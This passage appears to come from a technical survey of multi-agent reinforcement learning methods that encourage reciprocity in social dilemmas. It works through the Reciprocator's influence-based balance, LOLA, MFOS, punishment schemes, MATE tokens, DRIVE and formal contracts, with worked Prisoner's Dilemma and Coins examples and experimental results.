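The average, called the counterfactual baseline, weights each action by how likely i's policy was to choose it and holds everyone else's actions fixed. Zhou and colleagues adapted the measure from one that other researchers had designed to make agents explore.

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. Whatever the Reciprocator does, it gets 2 points more if its partner cooperates than if its partner defects. How much credit or blame the partner receives depends on its habits. Counting only the immediate reward, the partner's influence is:

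| How often the partner cooperates | Influence when it cooperates | Influence when it defects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| 50% of the time | +1 | −1 |
| 90% of the time | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| Always | 0 | (never happens) |

Value influence therefore measures departures from an agent's usual behavior. A habitual defector gets nearly 2 points of credit for cooperating once and almost no blame for defecting. An amTFT agent's baseline doesn't adapt this way, so a constant defector's debits stay large however long it defects.

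Value influence also differs from the debit in that it measures what the Reciprocator gained or lost, not what the partner gained, so a stolen coin counts as 2 points instead of 1. It also uses the policies that the agents are actually following, whereas the debit assumes cooperation from the next step on. If Blue usually takes the red coins it gets close to, each step toward one lowers Red's expected return, so Red can record some of the harm before Blue reaches the coin.

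### The balance and the reward

At each step the Reciprocator adds its partner's influence on it to a balance, B, and subtracts its own influence on its partner:

B(t) = B(t − 1) + VI(partner → Reciprocator) − VI(Reciprocator → partner)

It then receives a reciprocal reward, which is the previous balance times the influence it has just exerted:

reward(t) = B(t − 1) × VI(Reciprocator → partner)

A positive balance means that the partner has done the Reciprocator more good than it has received in return, so the Reciprocator owes the partner. A negative balance means that the partner has done more harm than it has suffered. The product is positive when the two signs match, so the agent is rewarded for helping a partner it owes and for harming a partner that has wronged it. This reward grows with the size of the balance. Researchers call it intrinsic because the designer adds it to the extrinsic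 reward from the game.

Suppose Red is a Reciprocator playing Coins and Blue takes a red coin, which costs Red 2 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, count only immediate losses and measure them against a baseline in which neither player steals. Red then takes three blue coins in a row:

| Event | Balance before | Red's influence on Blue | Reciprocal reward | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
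| Blue takes a red coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Red takes a blue coin | −2 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| Red takes a second | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Red takes a third | +2 | −2 | −4 | +4 |

Red's first theft returns the balance to zero and earns 4 points. The second earns no reciprocal reward and puts Red in debt to Blue. Red loses 4 points for the third and would lose 8 for a fourth. The balance therefore rewards punishment but also limits it. The limit takes effect late, though, because Red also gets the ordinary 1 point for every coin and so still gains immediately from the second theft.

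Without the subtraction, the balance would stay at −2 after Blue's theft, and Red would earn 4 points for every blue coin it took from then on. Zhou and colleagues added the repayment term so that an agent would not punish a partner forever for past harm or reward it forever for past help.

The subtraction also lets two Reciprocators stop retaliating against each other. If Blue is a Reciprocator too, its balance rises to +2 when it steals from Red. When Red retaliates, Blue loses 2 and both balances return to 0. Neither agent then gains reciprocal reward by continuing, so they can avoid the endless exchange of punishments that two amTFT agents get stuck in. However, the Reciprocators' balances are equal and opposite only if both agents estimate the same influences, which separately trained networks may not do.

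Equal retaliation is often enough to deter theft, even though the thief's gain isn't part of the formula. As with amTFT's debits, when an agent gains by departing from optimal cooperation, the victim loses at least as much, so equal harm in return removes at least the whole gain, apart from discounting. In Coins, the thief gains 1 point and then loses 2. This argument assumes a cooperative baseline, which a Reciprocator doesn't have. Zhou and colleagues prove no counterpart to amTFT's theorem and rely entirely on experiments.

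The formula also has a loophole, because the reward doesn't depend on who caused the balance. Suppose a Reciprocator has been cooperating half the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, and its partner never changes its behaviour. If the Reciprocator defects when the balance is zero, it gets no reciprocal reward and the balance rises to +1. If it cooperates in the next round, it earns 1 point for making amends and the balance returns to zero. By alternating, it could keep collecting reward for repairing damage it had done itself. This reward would stop once the baseline had adapted to the alternation, because an action that the baseline fully predicts has no influence.

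### Why the baseline has to lag

How quickly the baseline adapts also matters for honest reciprocity. Zhou and colleagues store recent episodes in a buffer and update the baseline from them periodically. They do this partly so that, while the baseline stays fixed, the learning algorithm can treat the reciprocal reward like any other, without calculating how a change in the agent's policy would alter the baseline.

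The other reason for keeping a longer record is to make the baseline harder to manipulate. If the baseline relied only on the latest episode, a partner could make theft look normal by stealing throughout one episode. With a longer record, the same thefts count as harm for several more episodes.

But the lag only postpones this. In Coins, the buffer held four episodes and the researchers updated the baseline after each one, so if a partner changed its behavior, the new behavior would have become the norm after about four episodes. An episode here is a batch of 2,048 parallel games of 32 steps each, so four episodes contain about 262,000 steps. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with sampled games, the buffer held one episode and the researchers updated the baseline every three episodes.

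A steady defector therefore ends up with a balance that barely moves. This needn't leave the Reciprocator open to exploitation, because without a reciprocal reward it pursues its own score like a naive learner, and a naive learner defects against a defector. Steady cooperators are the problem, because their cooperation also stops changing the balance, which leaves the Reciprocator little reason to cooperate in return.

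The same arithmetic limits the total intrinsic reward. If the baseline always matched the Reciprocator's current policy exactly, the agent's influence would average zero at every step, and so would its reciprocal reward, whatever the balance. The reward could still steer learning, since some actions would receive more than average and others less. But an agent that had settled into cooperation would get no extra reward for continuing to cooperate.

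### LOLA and MFOS

Zhou and colleagues compared the Reciprocator with methods that also try to shape what a partner learns, but do so by looking further ahead. LOLA assumes that its partner is a naive learner about to take one learning step. It predicts that step and asks how its own policy should change to do well against the partner's updated policy:

maximise J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here J₁ is the LOLA agent's expected return, θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' network parameters, and Δθ₂ is the partner's predicted step, which depends on θ₁. The original LOLA needs access to the partner's parameters or to the gradients the partner learns from. A version called LOLA-OM (opponent modelling) estimates the partner's policy from its behaviour instead, but its results are considerably worse.

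MFOS (model-free opponent shaping) drops the assumption about how the partner learns. It treats a long stretch of the partner's training as a single game, plays that game many times against partners reset to their starting point, and learns which sequence of policies steers them best. This requires partners that the designer can reset, which is unrealistic if they belong to someone else.

*AI Finds A Way (2026)* recounts that LOLA's developers were surprised when their agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without being told to reciprocate. MFOS independently found a strategy that game theorists had identified only a few years earlier. With either method, an agent may learn to respond to past wrongs, but the designer does not build in a stored record of what is owed.

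The Reciprocator does not look ahead to its partner's next policy. It receives its reciprocal reward within the episode, immediately after it acts. This reward stands in for a benefit that would otherwise appear only after the partner had learned from the action. The drawback is that the Reciprocator cannot detect whether its partner is learning from its actions. It earns the same reciprocal reward for punishing a partner that learns from punishment as for punishing one that doesn't.

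### A round robin in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The first experiment used a version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents know only what happened in the previous round. In this version, a formula gives the exact expected payoff of any pair of policies, so the agents could learn from it without playing out sampled games. Besides LOLA and MFOS, the tournament included M-MAML, which learns a good starting policy by looking ahead over both players' updates. A score near −1 means steady cooperation and a score near −2 means steady defection:

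| Method | Earned against a naive learner | What the naive learner earned | Earned against a Reciprocator | What the Reciprocator earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 | −1.06 | −1.03 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 | −1.08 | −1.05 |
| M-MAML | −1.25 | −1.28 | −1.13 | −1.05 |
| MFOS | −0.65 | −1.88 | −0.98 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.06 |

The Reciprocator finished close to −1 with every opponent. MFOS exploited it slightly, scoring −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06, but MFOS had trained on thousands of parallel runs beforehand. The standard errors are below 0.01, so this small gap is probably real.

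Two naive learners defected almost all the time, but a naive learner paired with a Reciprocator cooperated, and the two shared the gains almost equally. MFOS earned more than the Reciprocator did against a naive learner, but it did so by leaving the naive learner almost as badly off as mutual defection would have. Across all five opponents, including a copy of itself, MFOS averaged −0.89 and the Reciprocator −1.05. A designer who cared only about the agent's own score, and had the computing power for pretraining, would therefore choose MFOS. The Reciprocator's advantage is that the other player does better. Zhou and colleagues argue that agents able to exploit simpler ones could widen the gap between people with much computing power and people with little.

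### Cooperation that comes and goes

When the agents had to learn from sampled games, a Reciprocator still taught a naive learner to cooperate, but its own rate of cooperation oscillated.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the waves to the shifting baseline. At first the naive learner acts unpredictably, so its actions have a large influence, the reciprocal reward is strong, and the Reciprocator learns to play something like tit-for-tat. The naive learner responds by cooperating more reliably. As its cooperation becomes predictable, its influence falls toward zero and the game's own rewards, which favour defection, start to dominate. The Reciprocator then begins to exploit the naive learner.

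The repayment term then helps reverse the slide into defection. Each time the Reciprocator defects, it harms its partner and pushes the balance up, so further defections earn negative reciprocal reward. Meanwhile, the naive learner also starts to defect more often, which makes its actions less predictable and so restores the influence of those actions. The Reciprocator returns to cooperation and the cycle starts again.

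An amTFT agent would have no reason to defect against a reliable cooperator, whereas the Reciprocator's cooperation depends on continued uncertainty about what its partner will do.

### Coins

The Coins experiments used 32-step games and eight random seeds. The paper gives the loss for a stolen coin as 1 point in its text but 2 in its illustration of the game. According to the text, players who collect coins of both colours equally will average zero, which is true only if the loss is 2. With a loss of 1, each would average half a point for every coin it collected. The 1 is therefore probably a mistake, and the experiments probably used the usual rules.

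A Reciprocator taught a naive learner to take more of the learner's own coins. Both players finished with positive scores and continued to collect coins at a nearly optimal pace, so the learner changed which coins it went for, not how many it picked up. MFOS also scored well against a naive learner, but mostly by reaching the coins first, so the learner collected far fewer than when paired with a Reciprocator.

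Two Reciprocators quickly learned to leave each other's coins alone, averaging about 8 points each per 32 steps. The reported figure for a pair of LOLA-OM agents is about 2 points, but it comes from an earlier publication by LOLA's developers, not from a new run under the same conditions.

The Reciprocator never played MFOS or LOLA in Coins. LOLA's predictions would have failed because a Reciprocator doesn't learn the way LOLA assumes, and training MFOS against such a slow learner would have taken too much computation. The evidence that a Reciprocator resists more sophisticated agents therefore comes only from the Prisoner's Dilemma with exact payoffs.

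### An independent test

A tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* filled part of that gap in November 2026, with much less favourable results. Before admitting a method, the researchers checked whether they could reproduce its published behaviour. The agent failed to shape a naive learner in all eight runs when they used the formula printed in the Reciprocator paper, but succeeded in all eight with the code that Zhou and colleagues had released, so they entered that version.

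Like Reciprocators, the related method Advantage Alignment had reproduction problems. It failed all six runs of its check, and the researchers left it out of the tournament.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the Reciprocator finished seventh of nine. These are some of its results, in points per round:

| Opponent | Reciprocator earned | Opponent earned |
|---|---|---|
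| Naive learner | 1.08 | 1.93 |
| MFOS | 1.55 | 2.61 |
| Shaper | 1.83 | 2.39 |
| LOLA-OM | 2.47 | 2.72 |

It earned less than its opponent in all eight pairings, even against the naive learner. The MFOS result differs greatly from the near-equality in the original tournament.

The format explains at least some of the difference. Each pairing lasted 50 matches of 20 rounds, and the Reciprocator started from scratch while MFOS and Shaper had trained in advance. The naive learner could calculate the exact effect of every change to its policy, and it took large steps. The scores cover the whole learning period, so an agent loses points by cooperating before its partners have learned to, even if it eventually teaches them. But the Reciprocator also had 2,048 unscored practice matches against its opponent before each update, or about 41,000 rounds, which is more practice than a partner is likely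 to offer in real encounters.

Results in the other games were mixed. The Reciprocator ranked first of seven in Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves, though the next two were within 0.04 points. It ranked last in Stag Hunt, with 2.76 points per round against 3.34 for the naive learner, so the extra reward didn't help in a game that mainly requires coordination. When each method played a copy of itself, the Reciprocator ranked second of the five methods tested in all of these games, consistent with the original finding that Reciprocators cooperate well together.

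The Reciprocator also came last in Coins, but that result is weak evidence because games against each opponent ran for only 16 episodes. In the original experiments, the effect on a naive learner appeared after about 25. The preliminary check for Coins was also inconclusive. A naive learner took its own colour 62 percent of the time with a Reciprocator, compared with 47 and 53 percent in two control runs with another naive learner. The difference is in the expected direction, but one of the controls had passed the test's threshold for success.

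### What the agent must see and the designer must set

To calculate its influence on a partner, a Reciprocator needs access to the partner's rewards. Zhou and colleagues assume that every agent sees the full state of the game and everyone's actions and rewards. These requirements are similar to amTFT's, but a Reciprocator doesn't need to train a cooperative policy for either player in advance.

A Reciprocator could in principle estimate its partner's rewards from its own, as Morri and colleagues' agent does, but errors in those estimates would affect both the balance and the influence it is multiplied by.

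A designer also has to choose how heavily to weight the reciprocal reward against the game's own reward. Zhou and colleagues set this weight by hand, to 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in Coins. The right weight depends even on the units of the score. Suppose we divide every payoff in Coins by ten, so that a player gains 0.1 from taking a coin and loses 0.2 when one of its own is stolen. The dilemma is the same, but the balance and the influence both shrink tenfold, so their product shrinks a hundredfold. In the earlier example, Red gained 1 point from its third theft and lost 4 in reciprocal reward. Red would now gain 0.1 and lose 0.04, so the theft would increase its total reward. The designer would have to raise the weight to 10 to restore the original behaviour.

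If the weight is too low, the agent stays close to a naive learner, and if it is too high, the agent sacrifices its own score to reciprocate. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future agents should adjust the weight themselves, based on how well reciprocating works over several episodes.

The balance is also missing from the policy's input. The policy chooses actions based on the history of play, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is only one round long. If a partner has defected ten times and then cooperated, the reward still favours punishment, but the policy can't distinguish this partner from one that has always cooperated. In Coins, the network has a memory and could learn to track the balance itself.

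It is hard to tell from Coins whether it did so, because the game is a weak test of memory. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they lacked the computing power to try a set of larger games designed to test shaping over longer periods. They argue that a Reciprocator should cope with those games because it has the two kinds of memory they require. The balance and the network's memory cover events within an episode, and the baseline carries information from one episode to the next. But nobody has yet shown this in an experiment.

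### Does the extra reward change the game?

One objection to adding a reward for reciprocity is that it changes the game. If two agents receive points for treating each other well, they are no longer playing a social dilemma, and their cooperation solves an easier problem than the original one.

Zhou and colleagues concede that the objection has some merit when both players are Reciprocators. They reply that the reward encourages an agent to influence its partner, which may lead to cooperation, but doesn't encourage cooperation directly. The formula partly supports them, because a Reciprocator receives as much reward for returning harm as for returning an equal amount of good, and none for kindness when the balance is zero. The agents with reputations in Wu's experiments, by contrast, received a standing bonus for a good reputation.

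The experiments with naive learners are better evidence. The learner receives only the game's own rewards, yet it learns to cooperate because the Reciprocator makes cooperation rewarding. The Reciprocator itself, however, is not purely self-interested, since its designer has given it a second goal. The method shows how one committed reciprocator can change a selfish partner, but it doesn't explain why a selfish agent would become a reciprocator.

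Advantage Alignment reaches a similar formula without an added reward. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models (2025)* describes it as a change to the ordinary learning rule, derived for an agent that aims to influence a partner who chooses actions by their Q-values. An agent's advantage at a step is how much better things went for it than it expected. The method adds up the agent's past advantages, with older ones counting for less, and multiplies the sum by the partner's present advantage. The agent therefore becomes more likely to repeat actions that benefit the partner if its past has gone better than expected, and less likely if it has gone worse.

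The sum corresponds to the balance, and the partner's advantage corresponds to the influence. But the sum has no repayment term, so old wrongs fade with time and the agent can't settle them by retaliating. The sum also includes everything that has gone well or badly for the agent, whether or not the partner was responsible.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) has a similar name but addresses a different problem. It studies groups in which agents donate to one another and pass on judgements of the donors. An agent's donation affects its reputation with others, which affects how they treat third parties, until some of the effect returns to the agent. The method fits a model of each other agent's behaviour from public observations, then calculates how a small change in the agent's policy would alter its own reward through this whole chain. It uses no balance or intrinsic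 reward.

In the main experiment, the agent had to learn both when to donate and how to judge others, and it reached 99 percent of the payoff from full cooperation. Four rival learning methods ended up responding to everyone the same way. When no pair could meet twice in the same role, so that help could be returned only through reputation, the agent's payoff fell to 79 percent. The rivals did not include Reciprocators, and the other agents followed fixed rules. The work therefore neither extends nor tests the Reciprocator, which is meant to change partners that are still learning.

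### Soft debt between people

Economists have modelled similar accounts between friends and colleagues. In *Soft transactions*, Lau (2015) proposes that people track a "soft debt", which grows when they accept a favour and shrinks when they return one. One person's balance is always the negative of the other's, as it is for two Reciprocators whose estimates agree. The model includes the size of each favour as well as the number of favours, since babysitting and donating a kidney should not count equally.

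In each period of the model, one of two people needs help, and the other may or may not be free to give it. Only the potential helper knows which. Help takes place if the helper offers it and the recipient accepts the debt that comes with it. In the simplest version, the benefit is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to N, and helping costs a fixed fraction, α, of the benefit. The two people trade favours as long as neither would end up owing more than a set limit. Lau proves that such an arrangement is stable, for any limit up to half of N, if

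α < 1 / [1 + 2N(1/γ − 1)/π]

where γ is the discount factor and π is the chance that the helper is free. Suppose the largest favour is worth 10 and the helper is free 80 percent of the time. If γ is 0.99, the two can sustain an exchange in which helping costs up to about 80 percent of what it is worth. If γ is 0.9, the cost can be no more than about 26 percent. Close friends, who meet often and can usually help, can therefore keep up exchanges that would collapse between near-strangers.

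No such arrangement can produce every worthwhile favour. That would require people to help whenever a favour benefited the recipient more than it burdened the helper, however large the existing debt. But then a helper could pretend to be busy, avoid the burden and lose nothing later, so nobody would have a reason to help. The limit has to exclude some worthwhile favours so that people have a reason to do the others.

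The reason to repay also differs between the two schemes. In Lau's model, people help out of self-interest, because the more credit they have, the more help they can ask for later. A Reciprocator repays because its designer has added a reward for repayment, so it doesn't have to work out what a good balance will be worth in future.

A Reciprocator also has no fixed limit on debt, but the reciprocal reward has a similar effect because it penalises each unreturned favour more than the last. If Red keeps doing favours worth 2 points for a partner that gives nothing back, its balance falls to −2, then −4, then −6. Red loses 4 points of reciprocal reward for the second favour, 8 for the third and 12 for the fourth. Unlike Lau's friends, Red would then earn reward by harming the partner, even though the partner had never asked for the favours. The partner also cannot avoid the debt by declining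 the help, as Lau's recipients can.

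## Penalties, payments and contracts in place of a running debt

An amTFT agent has to remember a theft because it can only punish later, by defecting. If it could take points from the thief right away, it wouldn't need to remember the theft. In Coins, an immediate fine of slightly more than 1 point would make a theft unprofitable, whereas punishment by mutual defection can take more than 40 steps. Several research groups have built agents that settle debts immediately and keep little or no running balance. These agents need things that a private account doesn't require, such as a way to change another agent's reward, a protocol that everyone follows, or somebody to enforce an agreement.

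### Fines that depend on severity

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, let every agent fine the others. Agent i's total reward at each step is

total(i) = r(i) − c × Σ w(i → j) − δ × Σ w(j → i)

where r(i) is its reward from the game, w(i → j) is how severely it punishes agent j, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sums run over all other agents. A punishment at full strength costs the offender δ and the punisher c. In the experiments the two were equal, at 1.1 points each in Coins. Nobody receives the fine.

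To recognise a defection, each agent first trains a network to pick the actions by another agent that would hurt it most. The training rewards the network when the agent's own reward falls and adds a bonus for spreading probability over several actions, so more harmful actions end up with higher probabilities. The agent then stops training the network and uses it as a fixed detector. An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. The strength of the punishment is that probability divided by the probability of the most harmful action. If four actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, the first brings the full punishment, the second brings half, and the other two bring none.

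The amTFT debit is measured in points, but the detector's scale is relative. The most harmful action always brings the full fine, whether the victim loses 1 point or 10. Within a game, the detector still ranks offences sensibly. In a version of the public goods game that allowed small contributions, the strengths were 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 for contributing 0.1 points, 0.70 for contributing 0.2, and 0 for contributing in full.

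The only record the agent keeps is of whether its punishments work. It divides time into windows and counts its partner's defections in each. If the count has not fallen, the agent marks that window's punishments as ineffective, unless defections are already rare. Its probability of punishing a defection is 1 minus the share of past windows marked ineffective. If a partner always defects, the agent therefore punishes each defection with probability 1 in the first three windows, 1/2 in the fourth, 1/3 in the fifth, and 1/10 by the twelfth.

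This is the reverse of a debt, which would grow with every unpunished defection. Tang and colleagues say in their overview that more frequent defections bring harsher punishment, but in their equations persistent defection only lowers the chance of a fine. In Coins, a theft earns 1 point, so a fine of 1.1 deters it only while the probability of punishment stays above about 0.91. After three windows of constant stealing, the expected fine drops to 0.55 and each further theft is profitable. The rule does reduce the punisher's own losses, since it also loses 1.1 points each time it imposes a full fine.

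Tang and colleagues calculate how large a fine must be to make contributing worthwhile in a public goods game with five agents. Each agent can put 1 point into a pot, which is tripled and divided equally. A contributor gets 0.6 back from its own point, losing 0.4. If the other four agents each fine a non-contributor δ, then 4δ must exceed 0.4, so δ must be above 0.1. In simulations, a fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only when punishing cost 0.4 or less, while a fine of 0.3 was enough at every cost tested, up to 1.4.

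The method also reached high total rewards in four grid games. Besides Coins, these were a snowdrift game, in which clearing a pile of snow gives everyone 6 points but costs the agent that clears it 4, a Stag Hunt, and a foraging game for 12 agents in which some can take berries that permanently lower the value of the others'. The researchers also tried an untrained detector and a version that punished every detected defection:

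| Total reward from the game | Coins | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained detector | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Always punishes defections | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

These totals, which leave out the fines and the reward agents give up to punish, show that the detector accounts for almost all of the effect. The record of past punishments made hardly any difference when the agents trained together, because they soon stopped defecting. It mattered against programs that always defect, where the full method cut back its fines while the simpler version kept giving up reward to impose them.

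Agents trained with most of the seven rival methods kept defecting. D3C, which has agents mix their rewards, was the best of the seven in the first three games but did worse than ordinary selfish learners in the foraging game. In several rival methods, agents could punish others and had to learn that doing so could benefit them. Tang and colleagues' agents didn't choose whether to punish, because the rule issued the fines and charged for them automatically. The experiments therefore don't show that a self-interested agent would choose to punish.

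### Who pays the punisher

An agent can enjoy the benefits of a cooperative group while others bear the burden of punishing, which researchers call second-order free riding. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, studied this in groups of five agents that learned when to punish. Each agent played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner and decided after every round whether to punish. In direct punishment, agents could punish their own partners, while in third-party punishment, outsiders judged the two players.

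An agent lost 10 points when it punished another agent, and the punished agent lost 3. An agent that punished a defector received 7 points under one scheme, for a net loss of 3, and 12 points under the other, for a net gain of 2. An agent that punished a cooperator received nothing.

Direct punishment promoted cooperation when agents who punished defectors made a net gain, and it worked better when agents could choose partners by reputation. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment in the long run, and combining the two produced the highest level in the fewest episodes. But groups that used only direct punishment earned significantly more in total. A high rate of cooperation can therefore be a poor measure of how well a group is doing when the group spends heavily on punishment.

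A defector loses 3 points and its punisher receives a bounty of 12, so a third party has to provide the difference and certify that the target defected. Two amTFT agents need no third party, because each punishes defection with ordinary moves in the game.

Dasgupta and Musolesi also found a case where a longer record hurt cooperation. Every agent had a public reputation that rose by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for punishing a defector, and fell by 1 for defecting and by 3 for punishing a cooperator. When agents saw these totals while deciding whether to punish, cooperation was less likely to emerge than when they saw only the two players' latest moves. This is weak evidence against a running account between two agents, because a reputation adds up conduct toward everyone.

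### Tokens of thanks

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced fines with an exchange of messages that carry reward. Their method is called MATE (mutual acknowledgment token exchange). After each step, an agent checks whether its situation has become at least as good as it expected:

r + γV(next) − V(now) ≥ 0

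If so, it rewards its neighbours by sending each a token worth x points, usually 1. Each neighbour then applies the same test to its own situation, with the token added to its reward, and sends back x points if the test passes or −x if it fails. The agent learns from the sum of its game reward, the largest token it received and the smallest response it received. Because only the smallest response counts, a single −x is enough to penalise the agent, however many neighbours send back x.

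In Coins, suppose for simplicity that Red and Blue judge their situations by the present reward alone, with x = 1:

| Event | Game reward (Red, Blue) | Reward after the exchange (Red, Blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes a coin | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Red takes a red coin | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Red takes a blue coin | 1, −2 | 0, −1 |

When Red steals, it sends Blue a 1-point token as thanks. The token doesn't make up for the 2 points Blue has lost, so Blue rejects it and Red loses 1 point. Blue also has no reason to send a token of its own. Red ends up 2 points worse off than if it had done nothing.

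The exchange leaves no running balance. An agent that has just rejected a token will accept the next one if its situation is good enough, and an agent that has stolen ten coins gets the same response as one that has stolen only one. Phan and colleagues consider this a form of forgiveness.

The experiments compared MATE with naive learners, two kinds of gifting and LIO, in which each agent learns how much reward to give others. Both MATE and LIO learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Coins, MATE had the highest total reward and the highest share of correctly coloured coins, with both two and four players. In Harvest, most of the methods did about equally well with six agents, but MATE did best with twelve, and its cooperation lasted while that of the others rose and then declined. These results depend on the agents' forecasts of future reward. A version that ignored the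 future and compared each reward with the average so far ended in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Phan and colleagues then made one agent break the protocol. In four-player Coins, the group did worse when one agent stopped sending tokens, ignored the responses or took no part, though still better than a group of naive learners. In Harvest with twelve agents, the same changes had no visible effect. These results are for whole groups, so they don't show whether the agent that broke the protocol benefited. In the simplified example, a Red that never sends tokens avoids the penalty for stealing, but Blue also stops thanking it. Red then gets 1 point whether it steals or does nothing.

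Lost messages weaken the penalty quickly because a rejection has four stages, all of which must succeed. One agent sends a token, the other receives it and sends a response, and the first receives the response. If each stage fails 10 percent of the time, about 66 percent of rejections get through, and at a 40 percent failure rate only 13 percent do. Cooperation in four-player Coins began to fall at a 10 percent failure rate, but at every rate tested, at least half the coins that agents collected were their own colour. In Harvest, performance held up at 40 percent and dropped sharply at 80 percent.

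The size of the token matters even more. In four-player Coins, of five values from 0.25 to 4, only x = 1 worked well. With any other value, the group earned less in total than agents that moved at random. Smaller tokens were too weak to stop defection. With larger ones, a single agent often learned to bribe the others to stay away while it collected every coin. In Harvest, a token of 4 meant that standing near others and exchanging tokens earned agents more than picking apples. Senders lose no reward when they send a token, so agents can create reward by sending them. Like the Reciprocator's added reward, this changes the game the agents are playing.

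### When the value of a point changes

A token of 1 works in the Prisoner's Dilemma only because of the size of the payoffs. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, work out the condition. With MATE, two cooperators get R + 2x each. A lone defector gets T − x, its victim gets S + x, and two defectors still get P. Cooperation is the better reply to either move if

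x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}

With payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, the token's value x must be at least 1. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, the dilemma is the same but x must be at least 10. If the token were still worth 1, an agent facing a defector would get −29 by cooperating and −20 by defecting. Private accounts can have the same weakness, because an amTFT threshold is also a fixed number of points.

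Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE (dynamic reward incentives for variable exchange), does not use fixed incentive amounts. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward value to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this value from its own recent average reward and returns the difference. The sender then adds to its reward the lowest difference it receives, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it has calculated.

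Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and one player keeps defecting on a cooperator. The defector reports 5, and the victim, whose average is 0, returns −5. This swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with 0 and the victim with 5. Cooperating is now better against both a cooperator (3 instead of 0) and a defector (5 instead of 1). Multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies the differences by ten, so the incentives stay the same.

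That swap requires the victim to have been exploited for some time. In general, the defector ends up with its victim's average. If two players have cooperated for 99 rounds and one then defects, the victim's average is 2.97, so the defector gets 2.97 instead of the 3 it would have got by cooperating. The first defection is barely punished, but the penalty grows with repeated defections as the victim's average falls. The average therefore works a little like a debt, although the agents reset it regularly and it also falls when the victim is unlucky.

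DRIVE also takes points from players that haven't exploited anyone. In Coins, suppose each player has averaged 0.1 points per step, and only the player who collects a coin reports a reward. If Red collects a red coin, it keeps 0.1 points and Blue gets 0.9. If Red steals a blue coin, it also keeps 0.1. Red's reason to leave the blue coin alone is that Red will get 0.9 points when Blue collects it. In this game DRIVE therefore works largely by sharing profits, despite Altmann and colleagues' claim that it does not confuse legitimate differences in reward with exploitation.

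In experiments with unchanged rewards, DRIVE and MATE agents cooperated about equally well in Coins and Harvest. The researchers then altered the rewards during training in four ways: a steady rise, a decay toward zero, a rise in large steps, and an oscillation that sometimes brought the rewards close to zero. The first three had no significant effect on cooperation under DRIVE, which recovered after each dip in the fourth. Cooperation under MATE, which still used a token of 1, fell in every case except the steady rise in Harvest, sometimes to below the level of naive learners. LIO maintained cooperation in four-player Coins but not in the other games.

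DRIVE's weakness is that a defector has to report its own gain. In a two-player game, a defector that stays silent keeps the full temptation payoff and leaves its victim with the sucker's payoff. The same happens if the victim's reply gets lost. In a larger group, one truthful neighbour is enough to penalise a defector, but only if the defector sent its report. A neighbour can also penalise an innocent agent by returning a false difference. An amTFT agent works out the debt from the moves it sees, so a partner can't avoid punishment by staying silent.

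### Contracts signed in advance

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, let the agents agree on payments before they play. One agent proposes a contract that states how much each agent must pay the others and under what circumstances. If the others accept it, the payments happen automatically during the game. Otherwise, they all play the original game.

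In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, suppose the contract makes a defector pay its partner 1.5 points:

| Outcome | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −1 each |
| One defects | 0 for the defector, −3 for the cooperator | −1.5 each |
| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each |

When both players defect, the two payments cancel. The contract turns a player's 1-point gain from defecting into a half-point loss, whatever its partner does. Any fine above 1 point would make defecting a loss. The players don't need memory or repeated meetings for this to work.

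Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can see the full state of the game and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one in which agents act rationally even after unexpected moves) maximizes the group's total reward. Under the folk theorem, by contrast, debts and other threats of future punishment can support good outcomes but don't rule out bad ones.

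The reason is that the proposer can keep the whole gain. In the example, the second player would get −2 without an agreement, so it has no reason to refuse a contract that leaves it with −2. The proposer can add a clause requiring the second player to give it 1 point whatever happens. Both then cooperate, and the proposer gets 0 while the second player gets −2. Because the proposer receives everything above the second player's −2, it does best when the total is as large as possible. This split is also unfair, and Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge fairness and the reliance on a single proposer as limitations.

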